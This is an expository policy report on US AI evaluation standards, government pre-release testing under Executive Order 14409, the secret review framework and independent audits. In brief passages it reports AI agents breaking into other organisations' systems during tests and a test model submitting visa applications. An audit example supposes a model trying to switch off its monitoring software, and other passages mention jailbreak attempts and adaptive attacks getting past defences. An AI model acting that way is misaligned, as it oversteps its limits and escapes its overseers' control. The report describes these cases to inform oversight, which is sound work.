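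Stakeholders had asked NIST to produce standards quickly, to keep up with the technology, and to involve a wider range of people in writing them, which are hard to combine. The TEVV draft has been slow. Comments on the outline were due on 12 September 2025, and at the end of July 2026 NIST still listed only the outline. A companion draft on public documentation for models and datasets did reach full text that month. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) leaves out whole AI systems because documentation practice for them is less mature. This gap matters to buyers such as Heron's customers, who use a whole system, including filters that block some of the model's answers.

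NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmarks, is more practical. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and divided it into sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It advises evaluators to record their settings, look for bugs, quantify uncertainty and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. It also covers releasing transcripts (full records of what a model did), which NIST calls an emerging practice.

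The Princeton researchers liked this structure but thought that the draft paid too much attention to what models can do at their best. They asked NIST to make reliability an objective of its own, with four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** how it copes with reworded instructions or broken software.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
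- **Safety:** how much damage its failures do.

An average score gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer as to a deleted database, so the researchers wanted reports to include the worst outcomes as well. They also wanted reports to specify whether a person will check the agent's work, because an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

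The researchers' main request is to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, and a small laboratory may not be able to afford that for a long agent task. A sensible compromise would be to expect repeated runs when an agent will act without supervision and to let other evaluators report a single run, labelled as such.

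The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups were more concerned with the choice of what to measure, and they argued that a well-run evaluation can still miss the harm that matters most. They asked NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination: different answers to identical requests from people of different groups, and worse outcomes for one group overall. They proposed higher standards for systems used in housing, lending, employment and similar fields, including human review and monitoring after release. They also asked NIST to help build benchmarks for those fields and to say what an organisation should do when a test finds harm. Some of their proposals would "require" things of evaluators, which voluntary guidance cannot do. Their housing test is a single case, but it supports their main point, because general benchmarks would not have looked for racial steering.

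In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons considered the certifiers, regulators and insurers who increasingly use evaluation results. It asked NIST to give guidance on tests for certification and to acknowledge that many readers have no technical training. NIST may not have finished revising the draft by July, when the international network's guide still linked to the January version.

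In August NIST published the TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2), a framework that takes quite a different approach. An organisation builds its own assessment out of "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it cares about. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A hospital using Heron to summarise patient records might begin by stating that no summary may omit an allergy. It would then define what counts as an omission and construct a trial with old records. Doctors would use Heron on those records while staff counted the omissions. Finally, the hospital would consider what it can and can't conclude from the count about new patients.

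NIST said only that it might release the comments, which were due by 6 October. Marks, a risk adviser writing in a trade journal, wanted the framework to stay flexible. He had seen organisations become good at proving that they had completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. He does not discuss a drawback of flexibility, which is that two hospitals could both follow the framework faithfully and produce results that nobody can compare.

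The newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift, or how much AI helps people do a task. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST now uses the term in titles where it would once have written "AI", as in NIST (2026), a November bulletin about a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The change is awkward because NIST is trying to get everyone to use the same terms.

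Measuring uplift requires testing people as well as a model. Evaluators typically give one group access to the AI system, give another group only ordinary resources, and compare the results. They need people because a beginner may not be able to use the help of a model that scores well on an exam, while a model with a modest score may still help with the step where beginners get stuck. But recruiting people is expensive, and small studies give imprecise results. Suppose that 20 of 40 volunteers complete a task with the AI system and 12 of 40 complete it without. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is 21 points, so the difference might be due to chance. A standard for uplift studies would have to address this imprecision, as well as who the volunteers are, how long they have and how well they already know the subject. If the task is dangerous, the study also needs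 a safe substitute that resembles it.

### What NIST learned about agent security

NIST's request for information on the security of AI agents drew more than 930 comments by the March 2026 deadline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In NIST's own summary of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about them is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

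In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) count just over 80 comments as substantive. The most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to the frameworks that companies already use, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, its general voluntary guide from 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those who asked for this. A company that has organised its security department around NIST's catalogue of controls has good reason to want a supplement instead of a second catalogue.

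Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Georgetown center cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90 percent of the time. Testing an agent only against a fixed list of old attacks would therefore make it look safer than it is. The Princeton researchers argued in this docket that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 percent of the time. Such high success rates are hard to verify. To be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time, an evaluator would have to watch it complete about 3,000 tasks without a failure. For 99.999 percent, the evaluator would have to watch about 300,000.

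### Who should write the standards

Companies and their associations mostly want the private sector to lead the development of standards. Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape* quotes several of their 2025 letters to OSTP. ANSI, which coordinates the voluntary standards system in the United States, asked the administration to prioritize "private-sector-led standardization efforts" open to everyone affected, including the government. The subjects it listed included security, data quality, acceptable risks, benchmarks and monitoring. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted voluntary, flexible standards based on existing ones. TechNet, which represents technology executives, preferred industry-led codes that help companies signal that their products are trustworthy.

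There are practical reasons for this. The engineers who run large evaluations mostly work for companies, and an international standard saves a company from testing the same product differently for each country. ANSI and the companies also have their own interests. ANSI's business is standards, and a developer that helps write a test can steer it towards what its models do well.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, also supports voluntary standards but wants NIST to do more of the work. In *AI Action Plan* (2025), its letter to OSTP, CDT argued that standards processes too often crowd out civil society. Many of these committees are open to anyone in principle, but a housing charity usually can't pay someone to attend meetings for two years, as a company can. CDT asked the administration to direct NIST to ensure that such groups have a real part in the process.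 NIST's zero drafts partly help, because anyone can email comments on them before the committees take over.

CDT also wanted the standards to give harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and products that don't work, as much attention as help with chemical or biological weapons. It asked for guidance on whether a measure is valid (it captures the quality it is supposed to capture) and reliable (it gives stable results). For example, several reasonable ways to measure the fairness of a hiring system can lead to different conclusions about the same product, and small businesses that buy such tools seldom have a statistician who could explain why.

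Others put more weight on openness. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its Center for Research on Foundation Models told OSTP that open models let many kinds of researchers build on shared work. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that anyone can download, commented under all five headings of NIST's request on agent security, including the one on assessment. Open methods make evaluations much easier to check, because outsiders with a downloadable model, public test items and complete transcripts can rerun an evaluation and find mistakes in it. The Princeton researchers used transcripts to discover that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer service test, which the final scores did not show.

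Full openness doesn't suit every test. Published questions end up in training data, and Amironesei and Dunietz note that results that help a buyer can also help someone with bad intentions. The most extreme restriction is on the cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, which are classified. For most tests, though, an evaluator can keep the questions private and still publish the method, settings and a few sample items.

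Schwartz and colleagues think the argument about benchmarks overlooks the more important question of how people's behavior changes as they use a system. A benchmark measures a system's immediate output, such as whether a summary is accurate, but not what happens when doctors start to trust the summaries and stop reading the original notes. Schwartz and colleagues want field tests, in which evaluators observe ordinary use, and red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. They also want the people a system affects to help decide what to measure. In a March 2026 report on monitoring AI after release, based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies. Such studies are slow and hard to repeat, and most can start only once people are using the system, so the government cannot use them to learn before a launch whether a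 model can help someone attack a power grid.

### Is the science ready for standards?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the research on general-purpose models in 2024 as "preparadigmatic", a term from the philosophy of science for a field that has not yet agreed on basic methods. They counted four schools, which use the word "evaluation" in different ways. The TEVV school, based in agencies like NIST, comes from engineering and aims to certify products. The benchmark school ranks models on shared datasets. A newer "evals" school, close to the AI companies, searches for dangerous abilities by stress-testing models. The last school borrows from psychology and tries to identify the underlying abilities that explain a model's scores.

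If researchers can't agree on what makes a good test, a standard might make a bad one routine, and could also make it worse. Marks reports that NIST's draft on the TEVV-Athlon discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Schwartz and colleagues describe this happening on leaderboards, where developers tune their models to the test and scores rise faster than the models' usefulness. The National Fair Housing Alliance also expects developers to aim at whatever NIST recommends, but argues that this is why NIST should cover discrimination from the start.

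People who want standards now can reply that without them, buyers are left with scores they can't compare, such as Heron's 68 and 81 percent. A shared method with known faults at least applies the same faults to every model, and everyone can correct for an error once somebody finds it. NIST makes a related point in a report on the effects of AI standards, saying that standards are meant to help people agree on basic concepts so that evaluation methods are compatible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not want NIST to wait either, and asked it to set up a task force on definitions while all four schools continued their research.

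The reply is convincing for definitions, settings, uncertainty and the form of a report. These are ready for standards now, and most of AI 800-2 is about them. The formula for a margin of error is much older than language models, and reporting how many attempts a model had does not require a theory of machine intelligence. The reply is weak for test items and pass marks. If two laboratories use the same leaked questions, both will get the wrong result, and their agreement will make it look more trustworthy than it is. A pass mark also requires evidence that systems above it cause less harm in use than systems below it, and field studies have only begun to collect that evidence.

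The Princeton researchers are more optimistic, because aviation and nuclear engineers worked out how to set reliability targets decades ago. Those methods are a good source of concepts. But an aircraft part does one job under conditions engineers can mostly list, while Heron's customers may ask it to do almost anything.

NIST seems to have accepted much of the objection already. It chooses zero-draft topics that it considers mature enough, and it has kept specific methods out of the TEVV draft. The danger of so much caution is that people using the finished standard would share a vocabulary but still be unable to compare their results.

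### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in their draft states what a company must do before it can truthfully claim to conform to the document, and that it imposes no duty on anyone. However, ignoring the standard can become expensive once other people begin to rely on such claims.

Contracts are the usual way to make NIST's voluntary guidance binding on a developer. A hospital can refuse to buy Heron unless its developer promises to test every version according to NIST's AI 800-2. If the developer then skips a test, it has broken the contract. Federal agencies can set the same condition in their purchases, and the government is a large customer. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect insurers to use NIST's standards too when they decide whom to cover and at what price. Either party to a contract may want an accredited outside auditor to confirm that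 the developer kept its promise.

Courts can also give companies a reason to follow a standard. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what careful companies do. If a Heron agent deleted a customer's accounts, the customer's lawyer could ask why the developer tested each task once when federal guidance recommended several runs. A judge or jury would not have to treat the guidance as decisive, so a developer that followed it might still lose, and one that used a better method might win. But Wallsten and Oh Lam think a NIST standard would likely become the benchmark for reasonable diligence, and a cautious company will follow it to avoid the argument.

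Legislators can go further and name a standard in a statute, either by requiring companies to follow it or by protecting those that do. TechNet asked for such protections, known as safe harbors. Companies can still ignore the standard, but few will if following it reduces their legal risk. A safe harbor also gives the committee that writes the standard influence over the law. NIST plans to send its documentation draft to INCITS/AI, the American committee that can propose it to the relevant ISO and IEC subcommittee. If the subcommittee accepts the proposal, NIST will be "just one voice among many" there, according to Amironesei and Dunietz.

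Some of these documents are better suited than others to compliance checks. The documentation draft contains templates, so an outsider can check whether a company has filled in the required fields. AI 800-2 consists mostly of good practices that leave room for judgment. The TEVV-Athlon has no list of tests that every system must pass, so a law requiring companies to comply with it would require little more than doing some testing and thinking about the results.

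Because voluntary standards can become requirements in these ways, their details matter to competing companies. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam saw no company or type of company dominating the agent-security docket. They were more worried about NIST choosing between technical designs, such as those for the digital identities that would show which agent is acting and for whom. Several companies offered their own designs as the foundation, and if NIST chose one, every other company would have to build its products around it.

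## Testing before release

Developers can deal with a dangerous ability most easily before release, because no customer depends on the model yet. Outside testers can help only if the developer gives them access. The federal testing center gets access through agreements with individual companies. In June 2026, President Trump added a second, largely secret process for models with strong hacking abilities.

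### How a government test proceeds

Testing starts with an agreement like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which gave the center access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

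Suppose that Heron's developer has signed too and now gives the center's staff access to the model, perhaps in two versions. NIST reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The ordinary Heron refuses most requests for help with an attack, so a poor score on a hacking test could mean either that it lacks the skill or that it refused the task. With a version that never refuses, testers can measure the skill itself, which criminals could use if they got around the safeguards or stole the model. The testers also need the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards work.

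Evaluators from other parts of the government can join the center's staff for the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which Anthropic asked for in 2025.

After the test, the staff report their findings to the developer. In Heron's case, the staff show the engineers which steps of a break-in the model completed, and the engineers train it to refuse those steps. The center may then repeat the test. NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements", and the developer alone decides whether to make them and when to release the model. The center can keep testing the public version.

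By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The total probably includes tests done both before and after release, since NIST's announcement refers to both. NIST gave no breakdown by company, model or type of risk. The total shows that the center has had regular work, but not how often a test changed a product or how many models reached the public without one.

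### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The process that Trump created on 2 June 2026 covers only cyber abilities. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). NIST has only a consulting role.

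The departments had to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with outside organisations that the order calls "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

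Trusted partners are organisations that receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences. A company that makes software for power stations could use Heron to find and repair flaws in its own code before attackers have the same tool. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. If Heron's developer gave the government access on 1 March, the partners might receive the model on 31 March and the public some weeks later. The order sets no date for the public launch. It also sets no minimum length for the government's access, so a developer could offer five days.

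The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Heron's developer could therefore ignore the whole process, or launch on the twelfth day of a review, without violating the order. This clause applies only to that section, however, and doesn't take away powers the government holds under other laws, such as export controls.

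### The bargaining over 30 days

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Sacks wanted few restraints on developers, while Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles preferred that companies provide early access voluntarily, which is roughly what the signed order provides for.

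Companies wanted 14 days, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity publication. The final number was much closer to theirs than to the government's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

Sources disagree about whether the review in the draft order was mandatory, and only the draft's text could settle the question. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a compulsory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate models. LaCasse describes a voluntary review and says the signed order is almost identical except for the number of days. LaCasse's account is more plausible, because a president generally needs a statute to make private companies hand over a product. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report test results,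 and it still did not make them wait for approval.

Security professionals also disagreed about whether 30 days is long enough. Klaas Meinke of the security company Hadrian told SC Media that it is, because the risks fall into known categories and evaluators only have to apply an existing framework efficiently. John Watters, chief executive of iCOUNTER, thought 30 days was a reasonable start but said testers also need to understand how attackers could use a model's abilities at scale. They were talking about different kinds of test. A benchmark may take days to run, but finding out what skilled people can do with a new tool takes a lot of trial and error.

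Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted longer testing periods. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of staff comments by Rosen and O'Brien, he pointed out that outside evaluators working with AI companies had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given. A short test can prove that a danger exists, because one successful break-in is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since the testers may not have found the set-up in which the model performs best.

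Longer windows have costs, which a simple calculation can illustrate. The figures are invented. Suppose that five developers each release six covered models a year, at different times, and the government reviews each one for the full 30 days. The average number of reviews open at once is

5 developers × 6 releases × 30 days ÷ 365 days ≈ 2.5

With a 90-day window, an average of about 7.4 reviews would be open at once, and with the 14 days that companies reportedly wanted, about 1.2. But releases do not arrive evenly. If they came at random, five or more 30-day reviews would be open at once about a tenth of the time, so a government staffed for the average number would often fall behind.

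If each open review occupied ten specialists, the 30-day window would require about 25 specialists and the 90-day window about 74. The larger number assumes that testers use the extra time for extra tests. If they instead spread the same work over three months, they would need no more people, but developers would wait longer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs noted that the administration was asking for more oversight of AI while proposing large cuts to CISA, one of the agencies that have to provide it.

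These numbers also make the developers' objection to 90 days easier to understand. A company that releases six models a year launches one about every 61 days, so under a 90-day review, its next model would be ready for testing before partners had received the last one. The government could shorten the queue by giving a full review only to models that differ substantially from their predecessors, but it would then have to decide what counts as a substantial difference.

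### The unpublished framework

The departments met their deadline. On 3 August an official told reporters that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmark and thresholds were classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

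On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear whether the text was final.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people, that the review would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models were still less capable than the best American products, but a model too weak to cross the threshold would be outside the process anyway. The exemption makes a difference only once an open model crosses the threshold, and a test before release is then especially valuable because the developer cannot recall downloaded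 copies. One practical justification for the exemption is that a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the group, and *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported its letter. The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. The signatories argued that secrecy strengthens the largest companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A small company with a closed model cannot plan a launch around the review because, unlike its larger competitors, it has never seen the terms.

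Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, OSTP and the departments of Commerce and the Treasury. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out its objection that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without a law or any outside oversight.

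The two sides reached an agreement in September that narrowed the request, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October claimed that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of what the government withheld:

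| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

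The listed messages notify AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The date fits 高's report that in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case.

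The government has stronger reasons for withholding the partners' names than for withholding the framework. It said that the names come from confidential customer lists. Publishing them could also reveal to foreign spies which companies hold an unreleased model. The framework's rules about who sees a model, how long a review lasts and what the developer must do with the findings would be of little use to an attacker. The national security exemption also applies only to properly classified information, and Constantin had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Either that report was wrong or somebody classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November.

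Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to check how the government designates "covered" AI models without publishing secrets. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centers as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure premises and staff with the right skills. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

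These centers do not take money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered, but they are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which pays for several of the centers and would choose the assessors. A center that depends on the department for its next contract may hesitate to tell it that the NSA was wrong. An extra assessor would also use up part of a 30-day window, though Liu considers the delay manageable. The published criteria for partners seem easier to adopt because they would reveal nothing about a model's abilities.

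### What a test before release can miss

Even with more time and better assessors, a test before release can't cover changes made afterward. The developer may train the model further, loosen a filter that annoys customers or connect the model to new tools. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SC Media that the risks evolve after release, especially when companies connect a model to agents, code execution or their own data. Heron had five major updates in the eight months after its launch, so a single test before launch would have covered only one of the six versions that customers used.

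A partial remedy is for testers to record exactly which version they examined and for the developer to resubmit any version that differs in important ways. The testing center's agreements allow this because they also cover assessment after release. The order, however, provides for access only before a covered model goes to partners. The public does not know whether the secret framework contains a rule on updates.

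Models can also do harm before release. Developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes for a long time, and Joe O'Brien of IAPS notes that they never release some of them. A company might keep a model internal because it is too dangerous to sell, or because it speeds up the company's own research. The order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but it counts the 30 days back from a planned release to partners, and a model the company never plans to share has no such date. O'Brien therefore wants the NSA to include internal models in its benchmarking, whatever the company plans to do with them.

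Recent accidents support O'Brien's argument. According to 高, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed shortly before the White House meeting in August that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A government review timed around a launch could come too late to prevent such an accident, so it would have to begin before the company's riskier experiments, when the model may not yet be finished.

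The remaining weakness is that nobody has to act on the results, even under the order. Bearman wanted the framework to set clear expectations for what developers do with findings before they pass a model on. Some of the bills discussed later would go further and let the government block a release.

In practice, the government did stop a model, using export controls. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and days after Fable 5 went on sale, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that it did so.

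Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic understood that the government had since learned of a narrower technique. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone used this technique to find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

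That is Anthropic's account, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. The restrictions were gone by 1 July, but *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the company had still not received an explanation. If Anthropic is right about the flaws, the government imposed a drastic measure for a small danger. If the government knew of something worse, weeks of testing had missed it. Either way, the company could not rely on a favourable test to keep selling the model.

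This power also makes it harder to call the other processes voluntary. A developer that knows the government can shut a product down without explanation has a strong reason to accept a 30-day review, regardless of the order's wording on licences. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House's approach is a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials decide that its model threatens national security. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They wanted clear public rules instead of changing instructions.

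### Before release or after?

Some commenters wanted the government to do more of its testing after launch, because so much can go wrong then. Omaar (2025), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, asked OSTP during the consultation on the AI Action Plan to shift the testing center towards evaluation after deployment. Omaar thought the center's early work on benchmarks and pre-release tests had value but had not given regulators what they needed to write good rules. Omaar's main reason was that real risks depend on how people use a system as well as on how developers build it.

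Omaar's letter describes a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin who went into a nursing home after a fall. His insurer used an AI model to estimate how long he would need care and allegedly stopped paying too soon. A test before release could have measured the model's average error, but it would have been much less likely to show that an insurer would rely on the estimate when deciding about a particular patient.

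Omaar proposed finding such problems through a national database of AI incidents, modelled on federal records of faulty medical devices and aviation accidents. If ten hospitals each reported that Heron had left an allergy out of a patient's summary, the government could see a pattern that no single hospital would notice. A second database would list weaknesses in AI models, as an existing federal one does for ordinary software. Omaar also wanted the center to help build free testing tools that any business could use.

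New America (2025), a think tank, asked in the same consultation for rigorous evaluation of AI before and after deployment, in government and in private companies. It quoted a research paper that compares AI with bridges, medicines and food, which people trust because somebody has assessed them carefully. Drug manufacturers, for example, must run trials before a medicine goes on sale and then report side effects that only appear among a much larger number of patients. New America also warned that staff cuts at NIST would leave too few people to develop AI evaluation methods.

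The better time to test depends mainly on whether people can undo the harm. If a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly, investigators can find the problem in the records, correct the tool and compensate some of the applicants. The developer should still test first, but evidence from real use is likely to reveal more. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the first incident may be a disaster. Omaar's proposal would suit most AI products but is a poor fit for the few extreme risks that the testing center was already concentrating on.

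An organisation can also test a system before adopting it. New America asked the government to keep the safety practices in M-24-10, a 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office on federal agencies' own use of AI. Under the memorandum, agencies had to test a system in realistic conditions before using it in ways that affect people's rights or safety. The office replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept a requirement to test high-impact systems before use. A veterans' hospital that tries out Heron on its own records can find mistakes that neither the developer nor the NSA would think to look for. It can also enforce the result simply by declining to buy the product.

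### The September accord and the 120-day review

In September 2026 Trump and the chief executives of AI companies signed an accord on super intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that no court would enforce it. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, is now working out what should follow. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

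The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the group. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its work on the accord. The president's science advisers will write a report for the group on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". These topics go well beyond the hacking abilities covered in Executive Order 14409. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

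Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the vice chairs, is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It resembles the incident database that Omaar requested in 2025, although Omaar also wanted researchers and developers to learn from the reports. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A review tied to a launch date could easily miss an incident during testing. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but have not said what would happen to a company that reports late.

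## Independent audits: who examines whom, with what access

To find out whether a developer reports accidents promptly and keeps the promises in its safety policy, auditors have to read its records and question its staff, because testing its models cannot show this. The company has to grant that access. Access was already a central complaint when NTIA asked about AI audits in 2023. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors to their offices, on terms that let the assessors see much more but leave the companies with a lot of control.

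### The parts of an audit

An auditor can examine a model, its developer's procedures, or the accuracy of its developer's published claims. The imaginary audit firm in the first section checked a procedure, the refusal test that Heron's developer had promised to repeat before every major update. Suppose the firm also examines Heron itself and a claim on the developer's website that Heron refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests.

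The firm needs criteria to reach a verdict, and the safety policy is a poor source of them because it requires a test before each "major" update without defining "major". When the auditors find test records for only three of the five updates, the company replies that the other two were minor. More evidence would not settle that dispute. Accountants face such disputes less often because they check a company's books against detailed rules that the company did not write.

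The claim on the website causes a similar problem. The auditors repeat the company's 200 requests and Heron again complies with six, so the figure of 97 percent is accurate for that list. They then write 200 requests of their own, and Heron complies with 19. A customer would have assumed the company's figure applied beyond its own list. The company would pass an audit that checked only whether published numbers are correct, but it might not pass one that checked whether they mislead customers.

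Each part of this work needs different access. Anyone with an account can send requests to the public version of Heron. The test records are in the company's files, and finding out why two are missing probably takes interviews. The quantity of access also matters. Suppose that when employees use Heron internally, it tries to switch off its monitoring software in one of every 2,000 sessions. If the company hands over 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, the chance that at least one of them contains such an attempt is

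1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 39 percent

With 6,000 transcripts, the chance rises to 95 percent. Both figures depend on the sample being random. If the company chooses the transcripts, the auditors can find problems but can't estimate how many they missed.

Here the developer pays the audit firm $500,000, and the report goes to the developer's board, which publishes a two-page summary mentioning "opportunities to improve record-keeping". A hospital that uses Heron would learn little from the summary. If the hospital had commissioned the audit, it would have received the full report, but the firm might not have had access to the developer's files.

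A bad audit result has no automatic effect. The developer may fix its procedures, or it may hire a different firm next year. But the hospital can cancel if its contract requires a clean audit, and a regulator with the right powers could order changes. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA published after its consultation, describes accountability as a chain that runs from information through evaluation to consequences, which implies that an audit is unfinished if nobody acts on it.

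### What commenters told NTIA

About 1,250 of the comments to NTIA came from individuals, and nearly half of those objected to the use of copyrighted work in training. Most of the detailed advice on audits therefore probably came from the roughly 175 organisations that commented. Industry accounted for 48 percent of these, advocacy groups for 37 percent, and universities and other research bodies for 15 percent. An NTIA employee read every comment. Goodman reports agreement where a "significant plurality (if not majority)" of commenters shared a view, so many could have disagreed.

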